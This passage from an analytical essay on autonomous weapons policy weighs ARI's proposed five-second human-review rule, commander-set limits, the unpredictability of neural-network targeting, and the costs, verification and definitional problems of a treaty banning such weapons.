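ARI argues that oversight by a human on the loop fails in realistic conditions because operators trust the machine too much, have too little time and cannot think as fast as it works, so they approve whatever it proposes. A law that only required human approval would change very little. Rules would have to cover how much time reviewers get, what information they see and how many decisions they have to make.

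ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Defences against very fast attacks would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule. Suppliers would have to document an AI system's known failures, suitable uses and training data before the Pentagon bought it.

ARI draws on the Defense Science Board's 2016 study of autonomy and on work by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies the risks of autonomous weapons. Evidence from deployed systems and experiments supports much of its diagnosis. Patriot crews followed a wrong classification in 2003, and some of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment followed wrong advice. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, though, so reviewers don't inevitably approve whatever a system recommends. More time might not have helped the cadets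 who couldn't recognise the aircraft.

Five seconds is also a very low minimum, and the people in all three of the following cases would have complied with ARI's rule. Participants in the experiment had seven or ten seconds to answer one simple question. The Israeli officer who described reviewing Lavender's targets reportedly took about 20 seconds for each, although the military disputes that account of its reviews. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

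One person spending the minimum time on each target could approve 1,000 in 83 minutes. The US Army hopes to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, which would leave a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. That would break the rule, but adding a second reviewer would satisfy it. A limit on workload would constrain an army much more. If each decision needed ten minutes of someone's attention, 1,000 an hour would take 167 people working at once, and the army would lose a good part of the staff savings that Maven made possible.

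The talks in Geneva may not help with this problem because they concern weapons, and the ICRC's paper explicitly excludes decision-support software. ARI's five-second rule is also about autonomous engagements, so it might not cover a list of targets that officers approve one by one. Both sets of rules could therefore leave out the most widespread kind of delegation.

### Wanting control and having it

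The reassuring view also depends on leaders getting the control they want, which past cases give reason to doubt. Khrushchev had authority over the submarine B-59 but no contact with its crew, and the Patriot director whose order led to an American pilot's death in 2003 did not have an accurate picture of how the system was set.

Leaders may even delegate because they strongly want control. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, some teams accepted less say over nuclear retaliation to be more certain that it would happen.

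These cases support ARI's general point that formal authority is not enough. They don't show that leaders usually fail, because researchers notice dramatic failures and nobody counts the days when orders arrive and officers follow them. A useful study would record how often reviewers reject a system's proposals during real operations, and how often those rejections were right. Armies that log these decisions already have some of the data.

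### The commander has already set the limits

Russia and Britain both accept that a commander can exercise control by setting limits before launch, and US policy is much the same. The argument is that a commander who chooses the type of target, the area and the time has already made the important decision. An artillery officer firing at map coordinates does something similar, since nobody can call back the shell. Making a person approve every shot could leave a ship defenceless without improving anyone's judgment.

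Human Rights Watch wanted to keep such limits in the September draft but doesn't think they are enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who objected that weapons programmed in advance use force "without a sufficient level of deliberate human choice about the matter". This is a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, so better accuracy would not resolve it.

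The ICRC has a more practical concern. The commander does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, so they must judge beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict limits.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a drone hunting tanks will see three civilian vehicles, and has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking each for a tank. The chance of at least one mistake is about 3 per cent. If an army makes the area ten times larger and sends enough drones to search it for ten times as long, the drones might see 300 civilian vehicles, and the chance rises to 95 per cent. The commander limited the area and time in both cases, but in the second should expect the drones to hit a civilian vehicle.

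The record of deployed weapons supports the strict form of the argument. The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS even though it had a defined search area and a library of permitted targets, while the Navy accepted CAPTOR. Commanders have found limits set in advance convincing when those limits kept civilians and friendly forces away from the weapon.

### Old rules and learned ones

Most of that record comes from weapons that follow rules written by people. ARI points out that when Aegis or Patriot failed, engineers could trace what the program had done. A neural network's mistakes are harder to trace, and it can give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs differ from its training examples. ARI suggests that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Germany or Russia.

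This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on limits set in advance. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains that soldiers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably predict what it will do. If the drone's error rate was 1 per cent on the test range but is 10 per cent at the front, the chance of mistaking at least one of three civilian vehicles for a tank rises from 3 per cent to 27 per cent, while the commander would still be using the lower figure.

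The difference between written rules and neural networks is easy to exaggerate. Patriot's written rules still classified a British plane as a missile, and being able to explain the error afterwards did not help the crew. Developers can also keep a neural network from changing after training. It may still fail on unfamiliar scenes, but testers can examine the same version that soldiers will use.

The ICRC is particularly worried about weapons that keep learning after someone activates them. States might find these fairly easy to ban, because a commander could learn little from tests of a weapon that has since changed. China's description of unacceptable weapons already includes this kind of learning, but a weapon must also have four other features to fit the description.

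The older weapons therefore remain good evidence of how people behave, such as how much crews trust an automatic mode after it has worked in one war, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a learning system will pick the wrong target in a new place.

### If leaders want control, what would a treaty cost them?

Supporters of a treaty can use their opponents' main argument, that armies have no wish to use weapons they can't control. If that is true, armies lose little by promising not to use them, and they get the same promise from their rivals. Russia reasoned somewhat like this in 1868. It had developed an exploding bullet that it did not want to use or want others to use, so it called the conference that banned such bullets.

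Opponents can start from the same premise and conclude that a treaty would add nothing. Anyone who draws either conclusion overlooks that leaders want to decide for themselves how much to delegate, and to be able to change their minds. A treaty takes away some of that freedom even if it forbids only weapons they don't currently want. Reiter's theory would predict that leaders resist a binding treaty, because by joining one they would limit their own later choices. The Pentagon showed the same preference when it refused to accept Anthropic's limits while saying it had no plans to break them.

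Russia could have let other states negotiate a CCW protocol and stayed out, since a protocol binds only the states that join it. Its government may have expected a treaty to bring criticism or discourage arms customers even if Russia didn't join. If so, it expected such rules to have more effect than many sceptics do.

How much a military would lose under the treaty also depends on the treaty's terms. A rule against attacking where civilians are present would have very little effect on a navy laying mines for submarines in deep water, but it could force a brigade defending a half-empty town under heavy jamming to give up its best weapon.

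Even a leader who prefers mutual restraint has to worry about rivals that cheat. Suppose that a leader counts mutual restraint as no loss, automating alone as a loss of 1, both sides automating as a loss of 4 and being the only one without automated weapons as a loss of 10. Let c be the chance that the rival cheats. Restraint loses 10c on average, while automating loses 4c + (1 − c), or 1 + 3c. Restraint is better if

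10c < 1 + 3c

which means that c must be below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a leader who sincerely wants a treaty could still break it out of fairly modest suspicion. A treaty helps such a leader if it makes cheating less likely, easier to detect or less damaging.

### Verification, definitions and cheating

Detecting violations would be hard because, as Altmann and Sauer pointed out, the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one might be a checkbox in its software. In 2013 Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, proposed a partial solution. Armed forces would record what happened in each attack, including who authorised it, and give outsiders a short code calculated from the record. If someone later changed the record, it would no longer match the code, so inspectors could detect the tampering.

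Records of how a weapon selected its targets would help investigators after a suspicious attack, but they would not prove beforehand that an army was complying with a treaty. States would also have to let inspectors see records that might reveal their tactics, and a drone that explodes on impact would need to transmit its data first, which jamming might prevent. The US Senate committee's draft would require American weapons to keep such records, so part of the necessary equipment may exist even without a treaty. Inspectors could also check some physical limits more easily than a software setting. For example, a drone's battery limits how long it can search.

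Some states would probably cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous programme. Opponents conclude that such a ban would restrict only honest states. Supporters reply that a ban influences what companies design, what armies practise and what exporters sell, even if some governments break it. They can point to the ban on chemical weapons, which Syria violated after joining, while other countries destroyed large declared stockpiles.

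Software makes the problem worse because a state could comply for years, then switch to forbidden settings within minutes of a war starting. A treaty would probably do more to shape how systems are designed in peacetime and used in smaller conflicts than to restrain a government that is losing a major war.

The dispute over definitions is partly about which weapons to restrict. The ICRC's definition covers mines and ships' automatic guns, but not a drone that only locks on to a target its pilot has chosen. Russia's definition leaves out ordnance, which might exempt the V2U. If negotiators define the weapons broadly and ban them all, navies that rely on Phalanx will refuse to join. A definition as narrow as China's description of unacceptable weapons would restrict almost nothing.

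The ICRC proposes defining autonomous weapons broadly, banning a few kinds and regulating the rest. The definition would then matter less, but negotiators would still have to agree on the limits and decide what to do about a drone whose targeting lock shifts from the tank its pilot chose to the ambulance beside it.

Supporters may now pursue the treaty outside the CCW, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that treaties can take as little as 15 months, according to Bot Mutiny. Human Rights Watch (2024) favoured the UN General Assembly, where states could also consider human rights and the spread of these weapons to new users. No single state could veto a treaty there. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and they might stay out of this one too. A treaty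 without them could still discourage its members from buying or selling the weapons, but it would give a general facing Russian drones no more assurance about how those drones choose targets.
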